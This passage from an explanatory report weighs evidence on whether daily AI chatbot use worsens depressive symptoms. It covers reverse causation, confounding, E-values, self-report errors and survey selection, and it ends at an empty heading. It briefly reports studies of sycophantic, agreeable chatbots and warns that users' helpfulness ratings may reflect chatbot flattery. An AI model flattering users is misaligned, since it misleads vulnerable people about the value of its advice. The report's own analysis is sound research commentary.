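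But participants did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse than in the neutral or challenging groups. Most of the comparisons are also between styles of chatbot, so they measure the effect of agreeableness, not of AI use itself. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably point out that three weeks may be too short to see the full effect, but the claim that less satisfying company leads to depression is still a prediction.

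### Clues in the January survey

In the survey, only personal use had a statistically significant link to PHQ-9 scores (0.31 points), which is what one would expect if companionship or agreeable answers worsened mood. But if AI use worsened mood by displacing human contact, work use should also show a link, because someone who asks a chatbot to check a draft no longer asks a colleague.

Reverse causation would explain the pattern at least as well. Jobs largely determine how much people use AI at work, so low mood can't increase that use much, whereas in their free time people can open a chatbot whenever they feel bad. Lee suggests that distressed people may use AI as an undemanding substitute for human feedback, advice or company. Employment could also explain the lack of a link with work use. People who use AI for work generally have jobs, and employed people tend to be less depressed. The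 regression adjusts for income but not for employment, so it could hide some harm from work use. Only 707 respondents used AI for school, so the estimate for school use is imprecise.

The link between AI use and depressive symptoms remained after adjusting for social media use, which is compatible with both harm and reverse causation. Low mood could lead people to use both technologies more for distraction without producing a noticeable correlation between them, because its links to each are too weak. The correlation of 0.00 between AI use and social media use therefore doesn't count against reverse causation. The raw difference in PHQ-9 scores corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 with daily AI use. If social media use had a correlation of 0.10 with those scores, and low mood were the only connection between the two habits, the correlation between them would be 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

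Harley inferred from the same zero that AI probably displaces something other than social activity, perhaps "reliance on our own consciousness". But social media use is a poor measure of time spent with friends, so the zero is weak evidence of what AI displaces.

The link was clear only between the ages of 25 and 64. Lee notes that if AI simply eroded people's social abilities, one might expect the strongest link among the youngest adults, who are the most used to digital interaction. They did not show the strongest link, although the survey had so few daily users of that age that it could have missed one. Lee suggests that AI matters more emotionally in middle age because of work stress, caring for relatives and strained marriages. These pressures could tempt people to turn to a chatbot instead of having difficult conversations at home, which would fit the view that AI use worsens mood.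 They could equally make people depressed first, and the depression could then lead them to use a chatbot.

Frequency of use should be the best clue, since one of Hill's criteria for causation is that illness rises with exposure. The NBC story reported such a "dose response". The term may fit the rise from no use to daily use, but the coefficient is no higher for use several times a day (0.86 points) than for daily use (1.08 points). The confidence intervals overlap so much that the true difference could be anything from about a point lower for the heavier users to half a point higher.

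The plateau among the most frequent users fits poorly with both a simple version of harm, in which every extra session does a little damage, and simple reverse causation, in which the most depressed people use AI the most. It is also weak evidence about dependence, because the question measured how often people used AI, not for how long. Someone who asks five quick questions about spreadsheets throughout the day is in a higher category than someone who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night.

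### Purposes among Chinese students

In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) asked 3,283 university students, mostly in the Chinese region of Guangxi, about their purposes for using AI in much more detail. They measured depressive symptoms with a ten-question scale and found no link between symptoms and how often students used AI. (The standardized coefficient, the change in symptoms in standard deviations for each standard deviation of use, was −0.016.) Some purposes, however, were linked to more symptoms and others to fewer.

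| Purpose | Share of students | Standardized coefficient | Approximate difference in symptoms, users v non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information search | 87.0% | −0.089 | −0.26 SD |
| Translation | 61.0% | −0.058 | −0.12 SD |
| Writing assistance | 65.6% | 0.060 | 0.13 SD |
| Programming or debugging | 17.4% | 0.057 | 0.15 SD |
| Chat or companionship | 19.3% | 0.039 | 0.10 SD |

The last column shows each coefficient divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer, so that common and rare purposes can be compared. A sixth purpose, creative generation, was associated with slightly fewer symptoms.

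Cao and colleagues found no link between depression and how often students used AI, but this conflicts less with the January survey than it seems to. They asked about use "for study or work", and Perlis and colleagues found no significant link for those purposes either. The companionship result is harder to explain if chatbot use worsens mood. Lee predicted that companion-like use would have a stronger link to depression than practical use, but here programming and writing had links at least as strong. Getting help with debugging doesn't seem an obvious cause of depression. Students who are struggling with their courses may be both more depressed and more in need of help, and depressed students may have lost the curiosity to look things up.

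The study also shows how an average could mask harm. Students who used AI more often felt more competent with it, which was associated with fewer symptoms, but they also felt more anxious when they couldn't use it, which was associated with more. In the researchers' model, the paths from frequency of use to symptoms through competence (−0.017) and knowledge of AI (−0.008) nearly cancelled out the path through anxiety (0.037).

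This fits the idea of dependence, and anxiety about losing access to AI was more strongly linked to depressive symptoms (0.235) than any purpose for using it was. But the study measured this anxiety by agreement with a single statement, "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious". People who feel anxious about most things would probably agree, so part of the link may come from measuring the same distress twice. The students also answered only once, so the model cannot show that anxiety about access came before the depressive symptoms.

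### The social media precedent

Perlis and colleagues compare their results with research on social media, which has better evidence about the direction of the link. In *Association Between Social Media Use and Self-reported Symptoms of Depression* (Perlis, Green and colleagues, 2021), the team followed 5,395 adults whose first PHQ-9 score was below 5. By the next survey, 8.9% of them had scores at least five points higher. The odds of such a rise were higher among people who used Snapchat (odds ratio 1.53), Facebook (1.42) or TikTok (1.39) at the start, but not significantly higher among users of the other five platforms.

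Starting with people who had few depressive symptoms makes reverse causation less likely, but the researchers warned that social media use may simply be a marker of vulnerability to depression. Adjusting for how many people respondents had recently met face to face barely changed the odds ratios, so the results don't support the idea that social media worsens mood by displacing in-person contact.

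Experiments found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. Staying off Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was not significant after adjusting for the many outcomes in the wider project. On the PHQ-9, these changes would be about 0.3 to 0.4 points, roughly a third of the January survey's coefficient for daily AI use.

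The social media precedent makes a small harmful effect of AI plausible, but it can't show that one exists. People who left Instagram spent all the time they freed up on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Allcott and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gains to differences between these platforms and other apps rather than to more time offline. The analogy with AI is weakest here, because a chatbot doesn't show its users a feed of other people's lives. When the researchers tried the usual non-experimental methods on their own data, the results were "biased in unpredictable directions", and the January survey's coefficient may be biased too.

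### A small average and a few severe cases

An average across 20,847 people could miss rare, severe harms like the deepening delusions and suicide attempts in the newspaper accounts. If AI caused a severe crisis in one daily user in 10,000, a service with 100 million daily users would cause 10,000 crises. But a sample of 2,152 daily users, as in the survey, would have about a four in five chance of including none of the people affected. Even if it included one, and that person's PHQ-9 score rose from 0 to the maximum of 27, the daily users' average would rise by just over 0.01 points.

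The survey is also poorly suited to studying mental health crises, because the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm but not about delusions, and people in hospital are unlikely to fill in online questionnaires. The case reports can describe how a conversation contributed to a crisis, but they don't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway, and they provide no evidence about the mood of a typical user.

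It is also possible that AI harms a sizeable minority of users. Perlis told NBC News that AI use probably goes with worse mood in some people, and in a part of the interview quoted by the magazine Experience Life, he said that others probably see no change "or even benefit". The coefficient of 1.08 points is consistent with scores rising by about one point in every daily user, or by 11 points in one daily user in ten and not at all in the rest. Scores varied more among daily users (an SD of 7.2, against 6.7 for the rest), which hints at the second pattern, because an 11-point rise in a random tenth would increase the SD from 6.7 to about 7.4. But the spread would also be wider if a group of severely depressed people had turned to AI because of their symptoms.

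Researchers disagree about who such a minority would be. The Character.AI survey suggests it would be people with few friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophantic AI were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. They worry more about small changes in the typical user that add up across hundreds of millions of people. Evidence against an average effect would weaken that concern but do little to weaken the concern about people with few friends. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), the January survey's team later found no average effect on depressive symptoms, but wrote that harm to vulnerable people "cannot be excluded".

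## The case that low mood leads people to chatbots

People who ask a chatbot for help with their mood have usually noticed that something is wrong. This kind of use supports reverse causation, because the symptoms come before the conversation. It is unclear whether enough people use AI for this reason, and often enough, to explain why daily users scored about a point higher on the PHQ-9.

### Why someone with symptoms might open a chatbot

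Depression often disturbs sleep, and at three in the morning friends are in bed and clinics are closed. A chatbot answers at once, usually for free. The user can keep returning to the same subject without tiring anyone or having to face them the next day. The chatbot can explain what a symptom might mean, suggest ways to cope or offer reassurance.

Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard asked about these motives in a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, which JAMA Network Open published in November 2026. According to 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), a Ukrainian news story about the survey, 34.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support at some point, and 27% had done so in the past month. Among those who had, 58.4% mentioned that it was always available, 49.6% felt less judged than they did by people, and 35.9% mentioned that it cost less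 than therapy.

Many people with symptoms also have no therapist. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), McBain, Bozick and colleagues cite government figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. In their own survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, in early 2025, 13.1% had asked generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. A later survey led by McBain, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these users, 63.3% had told nobody, which fits the idea that privacy is part of the appeal. Among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for such advice, so chatbots don't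 attract only those without care.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports nearly 3% among adolescents in England. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review with estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users and a best guess of 27%. Much of the variation probably comes from the survey questions, since only some surveys count asking for tips on exam nerves as mental health support.

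### What people with more symptoms ask ChatGPT

Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), by Sehgal, Folk and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, instead examines 187,093 ChatGPT conversations donated by 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada. The participants also filled in the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about death and self-harm). A language model labeled the conversations by topic and by what the user wanted. The researchers treat these labels as exploratory because they had not validated them.

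| Average per person | PHQ-8 below 10 (571 people) | PHQ-8 of 10 or more (195 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
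| "I", "me" and similar words, per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Absolutist words, per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 |

People with more symptoms brought more personal trouble to ChatGPT, while those with fewer symptoms wrote more about work. People with more symptoms also used it more at night, which would make sense if they valued its availability, though Sehgal and colleagues point out that insomnia, shift work or caring for someone could also explain the late hours. The groups' wording differed in ways that match earlier research, which found that depressed people use more first-person pronouns and more absolutist words (such as "always" and "never") in their writing.

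These are differences between averages and are a poor guide to any one person. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the text of the conversations who had scored 10 or more. They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen person with symptoms a higher score than a randomly chosen person without them. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The best result was 0.591, so the classifier ranked such a pair correctly about 59 times in 100. At its standard setting, it found roughly 95 of the 195 people with symptoms and wrongly flagged about 184 others. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that it is far too weak for screening. The result also means that most people with depressive symptoms use ChatGPT in much the same way as everyone else.

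The study shows what people with symptoms use ChatGPT for, but not whether the symptoms came first. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 once, after a median of 13 months of active use, so most of the conversations took place before their mood was measured. The result was similar when the comparison was limited to the two weeks that the questionnaire covers. In that period, 6.7% of conversations among people with symptoms were about mental health, compared with 3.2% among the rest. Because the difference appears over both periods, it could reflect lasting traits as easily as a response to a recent period of low mood.

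### Stronger links where people seek help

If low mood leads people to AI, depressive symptoms should be more closely linked to asking AI for help than to using it in general. The odds ratio for depressive symptoms was 1.29 for daily use of any kind in the January survey, 1.46 for health questions in a study of nearly 100,000 young adults led by Yusen Zhai of the University of Florida, and 2.29 for recent mental health support in the Rutgers and Harvard survey. The three studies covered different ages and used different comparison groups, so the exact sizes aren't comparable, but their order fits the prediction.

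The Florida study used data from 2023 and 2024, when few people had much experience with chatbots. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports that about 47% of those who asked AI health questions screened positive for depression, compared with 38% of those who didn't. For anxiety, the figures were 52% and 43%, and the adjusted odds were 52% higher. "Health questions" covers physical complaints too, so some of these people may have been asking about an illness that was also lowering their mood.

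Among 675 students at two US institutions, 18% had used AI for their mental health. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* says that students with moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality were each about twice as likely to have done so. Adults in general show a similar pattern. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for such help, including almost half of those in severe distress.

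All of this would also fit the view that emotional conversations with AI make people feel worse, but one result from the Rutgers and Harvard survey is harder to reconcile with that view. 24 Канал reports that people who used chatbots for support were 50% more likely than others to turn to friends for support and 63% more likely to turn to family. This is what one would expect if people in distress look for help wherever they can find it. If chatbots mainly replaced human company, these people would probably confide in friends and family less. The survey found no statistically significant link between using chatbots for support and seeking professional help.

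Nearly all these studies are cross-sectional, so they have the same weakness as the January survey. The preprint *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety* found that more anxious students were more likely to use AI for health purposes, but this is the same association as the Florida finding on anxiety, stated in the other direction. People's own accounts of their motives are better evidence because they describe why a conversation began. But someone who opens a chatbot because they feel low might feel low partly because of earlier chatbot use. Establishing which came first takes repeated measurements, like those Folk and Dunn used to find that isolation preceded chatbot use.

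### Are there enough personal conversations?

Personal messages made up only 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite. David Deming, an economist who worked on the analysis, wrote in his newsletter, forklightning, that this contradicts a Harvard Business Review article naming therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit. If personal messages are this rare, it is unclear how they could explain a link between depression and overall frequency of use.

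A share of messages can be misleading here, because the January survey counted people. Someone who asks for reassurance once every night and a programmer who sends 200 messages a day are both daily users, but the programmer sends nearly all the messages. The survey's link is also weak enough that a small number of people could produce it. Low mood would only have to turn the 165 people calculated earlier, 3% of those with at least moderate symptoms, into daily users, and could leave the others' AI use unchanged.

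It is less certain that help-seeking reaches even 3%. In McBain's later survey, 5.8% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice did so daily or almost daily, which is 1.1% of everyone aged 12 to 21. Suppose the rate among adults is the same, and people with symptoms are three times as likely as others to ask for advice this often. Then 2.2% of those with symptoms and 0.7% of the rest would ask daily or almost daily. The gap of 1.5 points is half the 3 points needed, and some of these people would have used AI daily anyway.

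In the Pennsylvania histories, help-seeking appears to add even less for a typical user. The median participant with symptoms had 101 conversations in total, so a share of 5.7% means about six were on mental health. For participants with fewer symptoms, the same calculation gives about three. The difference is about three conversations over most of a year, which is too few to make someone a daily user.

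So open requests for emotional help probably explain at most part of the link. The rest of the case depends on less obvious uses. Someone who can't concentrate might ask for a summary of a long letter, someone who dreads a phone call might ask for an email to send instead, and someone who can't sleep might pass the time with trivia. A researcher would classify these conversations as writing or information, even though low mood prompted them. This explanation is plausible and would fit the January survey's broad category of "personal use", but none of these studies measured it.

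### Does depression reduce chatbot use?

Tiredness and loss of interest are symptoms on the PHQ-9, and people who stop cooking or working because of them no longer need help with recipes or spreadsheets. Depression could therefore reduce overall AI use even while it increases requests for comfort.

The Pennsylvania data give this objection some support. Participants with symptoms did not use ChatGPT more than the others. They had a median of 101 conversations, compared with 106, and had been active in 11 months rather than 13. There was no link with frequency among the Chinese students either. In the Pennsylvania data, the messages of participants with symptoms also contained fewer words about work. Low mood may change what people ask a chatbot more than how often they ask.

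That is a problem for reverse causation, because the January finding is about frequency. But Sehgal and colleagues excluded anyone who used ChatGPT less than once a week, which would have removed 74% of the January respondents. Low mood could lead people to take up AI but have little effect on how much they use it afterward. Their sample of 766 people was also small for this purpose, so the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.07, which is more than the January survey's 0.05.

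The harm explanation has the same difficulty. If heavier use worsened mood, the heavier users among the 766 should have had more symptoms, but the medians were similar.

There is little evidence that people become too depressed to seek help from AI. In the Mass General Brigham study, students with severe depression were about as likely to use AI for their mental health as students with moderate depression. This does not rule out a drop in their use of AI for other purposes.

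### What happens after they turn to it

Even if low mood explained the entire link in the January survey, chatbots could still be harmful. Low mood would explain why users have more symptoms on average, but not how those symptoms change once people start using chatbots. Similarly, people often start drinking more because they are unhappy, and the drinking can make them unhappier.

The more of the link between AI use and depression comes from low mood leading people to AI, the less of it can come from AI causing harm. AI might even relieve symptoms, just as painkillers relieve pain even though people who take them are more likely to be in pain. Nobody has measured how strongly low mood drives people to AI well enough to work out how much of the link, if any, is due to harm.

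Zhai describes one way help-seeking could backfire. A person worried about a symptom asks an AI system for reassurance, but the answer raises a new doubt and leads to another question. Zhai thinks repeating this cycle "could reinforce rumination, health anxiety or other distress". A search engine mostly returns links, whereas a chatbot answers each follow-up directly, often with unwarranted confidence. Zhai presents the cycle as a possibility, and his study did not test it.

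In McBain's later survey, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, although most of them chose "somewhat" rather than "very". Powers Health's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* (2026) reports that the researchers warned such ratings may reflect flattery rather than the quality of the advice. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many bad moods lift by themselves, so they can credit a chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

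A benefit from one product may not carry over to another. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomized trial that suggested a benefit from a chatbot trained to discuss mental health symptoms, but most people who turn to AI when they feel low use general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. In the Pennsylvania histories, users with more symptoms disclosed more than other users and asked for support about twice as often. But in conversations about health or mental health, ChatGPT recommended seeing a professional at nearly the same rate for both groups (16.9% and 16.0%, respectively).

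## The case that neither causes the other

Daily AI users could have more depressive symptoms even if AI use and mood had no effect on each other. A third factor, such as a long illness, might increase both AI use and depressive symptoms. Or the survey might show a link that doesn't exist in the population, because of how people describe their habits or which people fill in online surveys.

### Shared causes the survey left out

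Perlis and colleagues adjusted for demographic traits, but not for earlier psychiatric diagnoses, isolation, job loss, physical illness or sleep.

Each of these could raise both AI use and PHQ-9 scores. Someone who has just lost a job may use a chatbot to write applications and fill long days. Someone with a chronic illness may ask it about symptoms. A person previously diagnosed with attention deficit disorder, which often goes with depression, may rely on it to plan the day. Lee adds a lack of confidence in dealing with others to these possible causes.

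Poor sleep and illness can also raise a PHQ-9 score without low mood, because the questionnaire asks about sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration. A nurse on night shifts could score 3 for poor sleep, 2 for tiredness and 1 for trouble concentrating while feeling cheerful, and might talk to ChatGPT at four in the morning because nobody else is awake. If an extra one in six daily users had six such points, their average score would rise by 1 point, which is nearly the whole 1.08-point difference.

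Shared causes can also hide a link, as employment may do for AI use at work. The team could probably check this, because COVID States' *survey methodology* lists employment, children and relationships among the topics its surveys cover.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a measure called the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It is the minimum strength of the links a hidden factor would need with both the exposure and the outcome to fully explain the association between them.

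Two ratios determine how much a hidden factor can distort a comparison. Let *r* be how many times as common the factor is among daily users as among other people, and *s* how many times as likely it makes symptoms. The factor can inflate the risk ratio (the percentage with symptoms in one group divided by the percentage in the other) by at most

*r*·*s* / (*r* + *s* − 1)

The E-value is what *r* and *s* would have to be, if they were equal, for this expression to reach the observed risk ratio, RR. Solving for it gives

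E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The January survey reported an odds ratio of 1.29, but odds ratios exaggerate the risk ratio when an outcome is common. If more than about 15% of people have the outcome, VanderWeele and Ding recommend using the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio. Here that gives a risk ratio of about 1.14 and an E-value of about 1.5. The same conversion of the odds ratio's lower confidence limit, 1.15, gives an E-value of about 1.35. This approximation is a little low, since the percentages, about 31% against 25.9%, give a risk ratio of 1.20 and an E-value of about 1.7 (1.45 for the lower limit).

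A factor that was 1.5 to 1.7 times as common among daily users and made symptoms 1.5 to 1.7 times as likely could therefore explain the link entirely. Those are weak associations. In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections, and the E-value was 7.2. In another, on breastfeeding and childhood leukemia, the E-value was 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the confidence limit, and they thought confounding of strength 1.4 "does not seem implausible".

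They also suggest comparing the E-value with the traits a study measured. Daily users in the January survey were 2.0 times as likely as other respondents to have a graduate degree, 1.9 times as likely to have a household income of $100,000 or more, and 1.5 times as likely to live in a city. Differences of the required size are therefore common between the two groups, but a hidden factor would have to differ by that much after adjustment for the measured traits.

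But the E-value describes the worst case, and most real factors would distort the result less. A factor at the E-value of 1.7 explains the whole link only if nearly every daily user has it, along with 59% of everyone else, and isolation is not that common. Suppose 34% of daily users and 20% of other people were isolated, a ratio of 1.7, and isolation made symptoms 1.7 times as likely. Daily users would then have symptoms about 9% more often than other people, not the observed 20%. To produce the whole link by itself at those rates, isolation would have to triple the chance of symptoms. A history of depression might well triple it, and several weaker factors could together produce the link.

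VanderWeele and Ding warn that a small E-value means the evidence for an effect is weak, but is not evidence that the effect is absent. AI use might still worsen mood by exactly as much as the coefficient suggests. In their later emulated trial, Perlis and colleagues considered confounding a possible explanation for the January link.

### Richer, better educated and more often male

Judging by income, education and gender, daily users should have had fewer depressive symptoms than other people, since depression is usually less common among the rich, the well educated and men. In the Pennsylvania study of ChatGPT histories by Sehgal and colleagues, for example, women made up 58% of the participants with at least moderate symptoms and 43% of the rest. But judging by age, daily users should have had more symptoms. Older Americans generally report fewer symptoms than younger ones, and people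 aged 65 and over made up only 7% of the daily users, compared with 22% of the others.

Adjusting for all the demographic traits together lowered the odds ratio from about 1.35 to 1.29, so the traits associated with more depression slightly outweighed those associated with less. Poverty and poor schooling can't explain why daily users have more symptoms, because daily users tend to be better off and better educated. But the small net change doesn't establish that the link is robust, because it could result from large adjustments in opposite directions, and a slight error in one of them would change the adjusted odds ratio.

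The model's categories were broad enough for this to matter. Its top income band starts at $100,000. If daily users in that band earn more than the other people in it, the model has not fully adjusted for income, and the true link is stronger than the published one. If daily users in the 25-to-44 age band were three years younger on average than the others in it, and PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.1 points with each year of age (both figures are invented), age would account for 0.3 of the 1.22-point difference in that group. Unmeasured traits probably also distort the link, with some making it look stronger and others making it look weaker.

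### Do people know how much they use AI?

In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Ferguson said that people with depression "are known to overestimate their technology use causing false correlations". Ellis complained that the article's title refers to "use" when the researchers had only self-reports, which he called "far from perfect" for smartphones and social media and "equally problematic here".

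Harley was kinder, finding the survey well conducted, with a decent sample and standard questionnaires. But he also called it a fairly straightforward replication of earlier studies that linked low mood to social media, smartphones and video games. All these technologies may be bad for mood, or researchers may keep finding the same small correlation because they keep measuring use in the same flawed way.

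Ferguson's claim has some support. In *The role of depression in the discrepancy between estimated and actual smartphone use*, Sewall and Parry (2021) asked 325 iPhone owners to estimate their past week's use and compared the estimates with the phones' records. Depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with recorded use, and more with overestimating than with underestimating. The link between depression and inaccuracy was also stronger among light users, and most Americans were light users of AI in spring 2025.

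Errors in self-reported digital media use are generally large. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues, *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*, combined 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people and found a correlation of only 0.38 between reported and logged use. The average estimate was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in half of the other 46 and too low in the rest.

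Errors in reported use that are unrelated to mood would make the link look weaker than it is. If reported AI use also had a correlation of 0.38 with actual use, the January survey's correlation of roughly 0.05 between daily use and symptoms would imply a true correlation of about 0.13 (0.05 / 0.38). Only errors that depend on mood, like the ones Sewall and Parry found, can create the appearance of a link where none exists.

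Exaggerated AI use could explain the whole link only if it were fairly common among people with depressive symptoms. About 165 of them would have to be in the daily group by mistake, most likely people who really use AI several times a week. Roughly 525 people with symptoms would then belong in the several-times-a-week group, and about three in ten of them would have to have reported daily use, while nobody without symptoms exaggerated. Exaggeration on that scale seems unlikely, though a smaller amount could account for part of the link.

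Differences in candor could also link the survey's answers about AI use and depression. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs as Oracles* that stigma makes people reluctant to show researchers their AI conversations, and many people are also reluctant to admit to depression. Frank respondents would therefore be more likely to report both, while guarded respondents might report neither even if they were depressed and used AI.

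There is less research on how accurately people report their AI use, and the findings are mixed. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 people ranked the ways they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Participants tended to think they asked for help in working things out, when more often they asked what to think or do. This is a reason to distrust people's answers about what they use AI for, but it provides little evidence about how accurately they report how often they use it.

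Self-reports may be accurate enough to show whether someone used AI at all. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed a random group of students to use AI for a learning task. Permission raised the share using AI by 65.9 percentage points according to account logs, and by 60.9 points according to the students. But people may underestimate how readily they turn to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when they had the chance.

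In the Pennsylvania histories, people with and without moderate symptoms had nearly the same number of logged conversations. This is the most direct evidence for Ferguson and Ellis's view, but the study covered only regular users and was too small to be conclusive.

Perlis and colleagues got matching results from a second version of the question, so confusion about the word "AI" is an unlikely explanation. The match doesn't rule out exaggeration, because a person who overstates their use under one name will probably overstate it under another.

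### Careless answers

Some people click through paid surveys without reading them. Their answers add noise and can also create a link between the exposure and the outcome when both are fairly uncommon.

People who answer a survey at random are more likely than other respondents to look like depressed, daily AI users. They have a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of choosing one of the two daily options on the AI question, whereas 10% of the sample chose one. Their answers to the nine PHQ-9 questions would total 13.5 on average and reach 10, the cutoff for moderate symptoms, about 88% of the time, compared with 26% in the sample. Suppose such people made up 5% of the sample, and AI use and mood were unrelated among everyone else. About 32% of the apparent daily users would then have at least moderate symptoms, against 26% of the others, which is almost exactly what the survey found.

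The survey project tries to keep such people out. According to COVID States, it uses a CAPTCHA test against bots and drops anyone who fails either of two questions that tell respondents which answer to choose. If each question had five options, a person clicking at random would pass both about once in 25 attempts. The team also looks for rushed questionnaires, long runs of identical answers, households of more than 20 relatives, and Democrats who call themselves "very conservative". It removes people who fail several of these checks. In total, the filtering removes 1% to 3% of completed questionnaires.

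Few people seem to have answered the survey at random, judging by its data on social media. Respondents also reported how often they posted on each of eight platforms, and anyone clicking at random would almost certainly have claimed to post daily on at least one. If 5% of the sample had done this, about 13% of daily AI users would appear to be daily posters, compared with 4% of other people. The actual figures were 4.8% and 5.0%. So random clicking probably explains very little of the link between AI use and depression, unless genuine AI users post much less than other people, which would offset the random answers.

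### Who joins a survey panel

People who sign up to answer questionnaires for small rewards are unusual, and this can distort the link even if every answer is true. It depends on how likely four kinds of people are to take part: those with both daily AI use and symptoms, those with only one of the two, and those with neither. The odds ratio in the panel equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by

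(rate for both × rate for neither) / (rate for AI only × rate for symptoms only)

The participation rates below are invented, but only their proportions matter.

| Neither | Daily AI use only | Symptoms only | Both | Odds ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 4.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 4.0% | 0.89 |
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 5.8% | 1.29 |

In the top row, daily users and people with symptoms are both overrepresented, but the odds ratio is still correct. In the middle row, having both traits raises a person's chance of joining a little less, which hides part of any real link. This could happen if people join either because they are stuck at home or because they like technology, and one reason is usually enough. In the bottom row, panels especially attract people with both traits, perhaps because they are lonely and online all day. That alone would produce the published odds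 ratio of 1.29, even if AI use and depression were unrelated in the population.

Weighting does not repair this, because the distortion in the table could occur within every demographic group.

The team also argues that its surveys have a good record of accuracy. Radford, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalizability of the COVID States survey*, compared its estimates with other sources, including a random-sample survey on COVID-19 vaccines, and found differences of 1% to 7%. The larger differences were mostly in small states and on questions that were worded differently. *Using Opt-In Non-Probability Surveys to Estimate COVID-19 Infection and Vaccination Rates* (2026), which Perlis co-wrote, also reports close agreement with outside figures. COVID States says its estimates of depressive symptoms closely match those from other sources too.

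These are real strengths that many opt-in surveys lack. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* quotes a 2010 task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which concluded that samples not drawn at random are "generally less accurate". A later task force found that such samples had often done well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear for more complex surveys. The checks on the COVID States data mostly compare single percentages, such as the share of people vaccinated. A panel could include the right share of depressed people and the right share of daily AI users and still include too many people who are both.

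### Is the link too small to matter?

Ferguson called the effects trivial and suspected that the correlations were "false positives". He also blamed moral panic about technology, which he said can be profitable and leads people to hype weak evidence.

Chance is not a good explanation for the result. If chatbot use and depression were unrelated, random samples of this size would produce an odds ratio as far from 1 as 1.29 about once in 30,000 surveys. But COVID States says that significance tests and confidence intervals are "technically inappropriate" for samples like its own, and that it uses them as an approximation. These methods account for random sampling error, but not for exaggeration, careless answers or selective participation in the survey.

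Ferguson's argument about size is stronger, because a small bias can produce a weak link. VanderWeele and Ding make the same point about hidden factors when they explain why Hill counted the strength of an association as evidence for a cause. The link between smoking and lung cancer is too strong to be explained by a few hundred people rounding up their answers.

If it were real, an effect of about 0.16 SD would matter to health services because so many people use AI, even though a single user would hardly notice a one-point change on the PHQ-9. Perlis and colleagues justify further research partly on these grounds. The US has roughly 265 million adults, and if 10.3% of them use AI daily, as in the survey, that is about 27 million people. Five extra cases per hundred daily users would mean about 1.4 million more people with at least moderate symptoms who might need treatment, with a confidence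 interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.2 million. This calculation assumes that AI use caused the whole difference. If a shared cause or a reporting artefact produced it instead, the number of people whom AI made depressed could be zero.

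## The same team's test with people surveyed more than once

Daily AI use could account for 1.4 million extra people with symptoms or for none, depending on how people's moods change after they use AI. On 13 May 2026, the eight researchers behind the January survey published a study in BMJ Mental Health that followed people over time. Perlis and colleagues found no sign that frequent AI users became more depressed over the following months than people who used it less. They arranged existing survey answers to imitate a randomized trial, without assigning anyone to use AI, a method called target trial emulation.

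### How target trial emulation works

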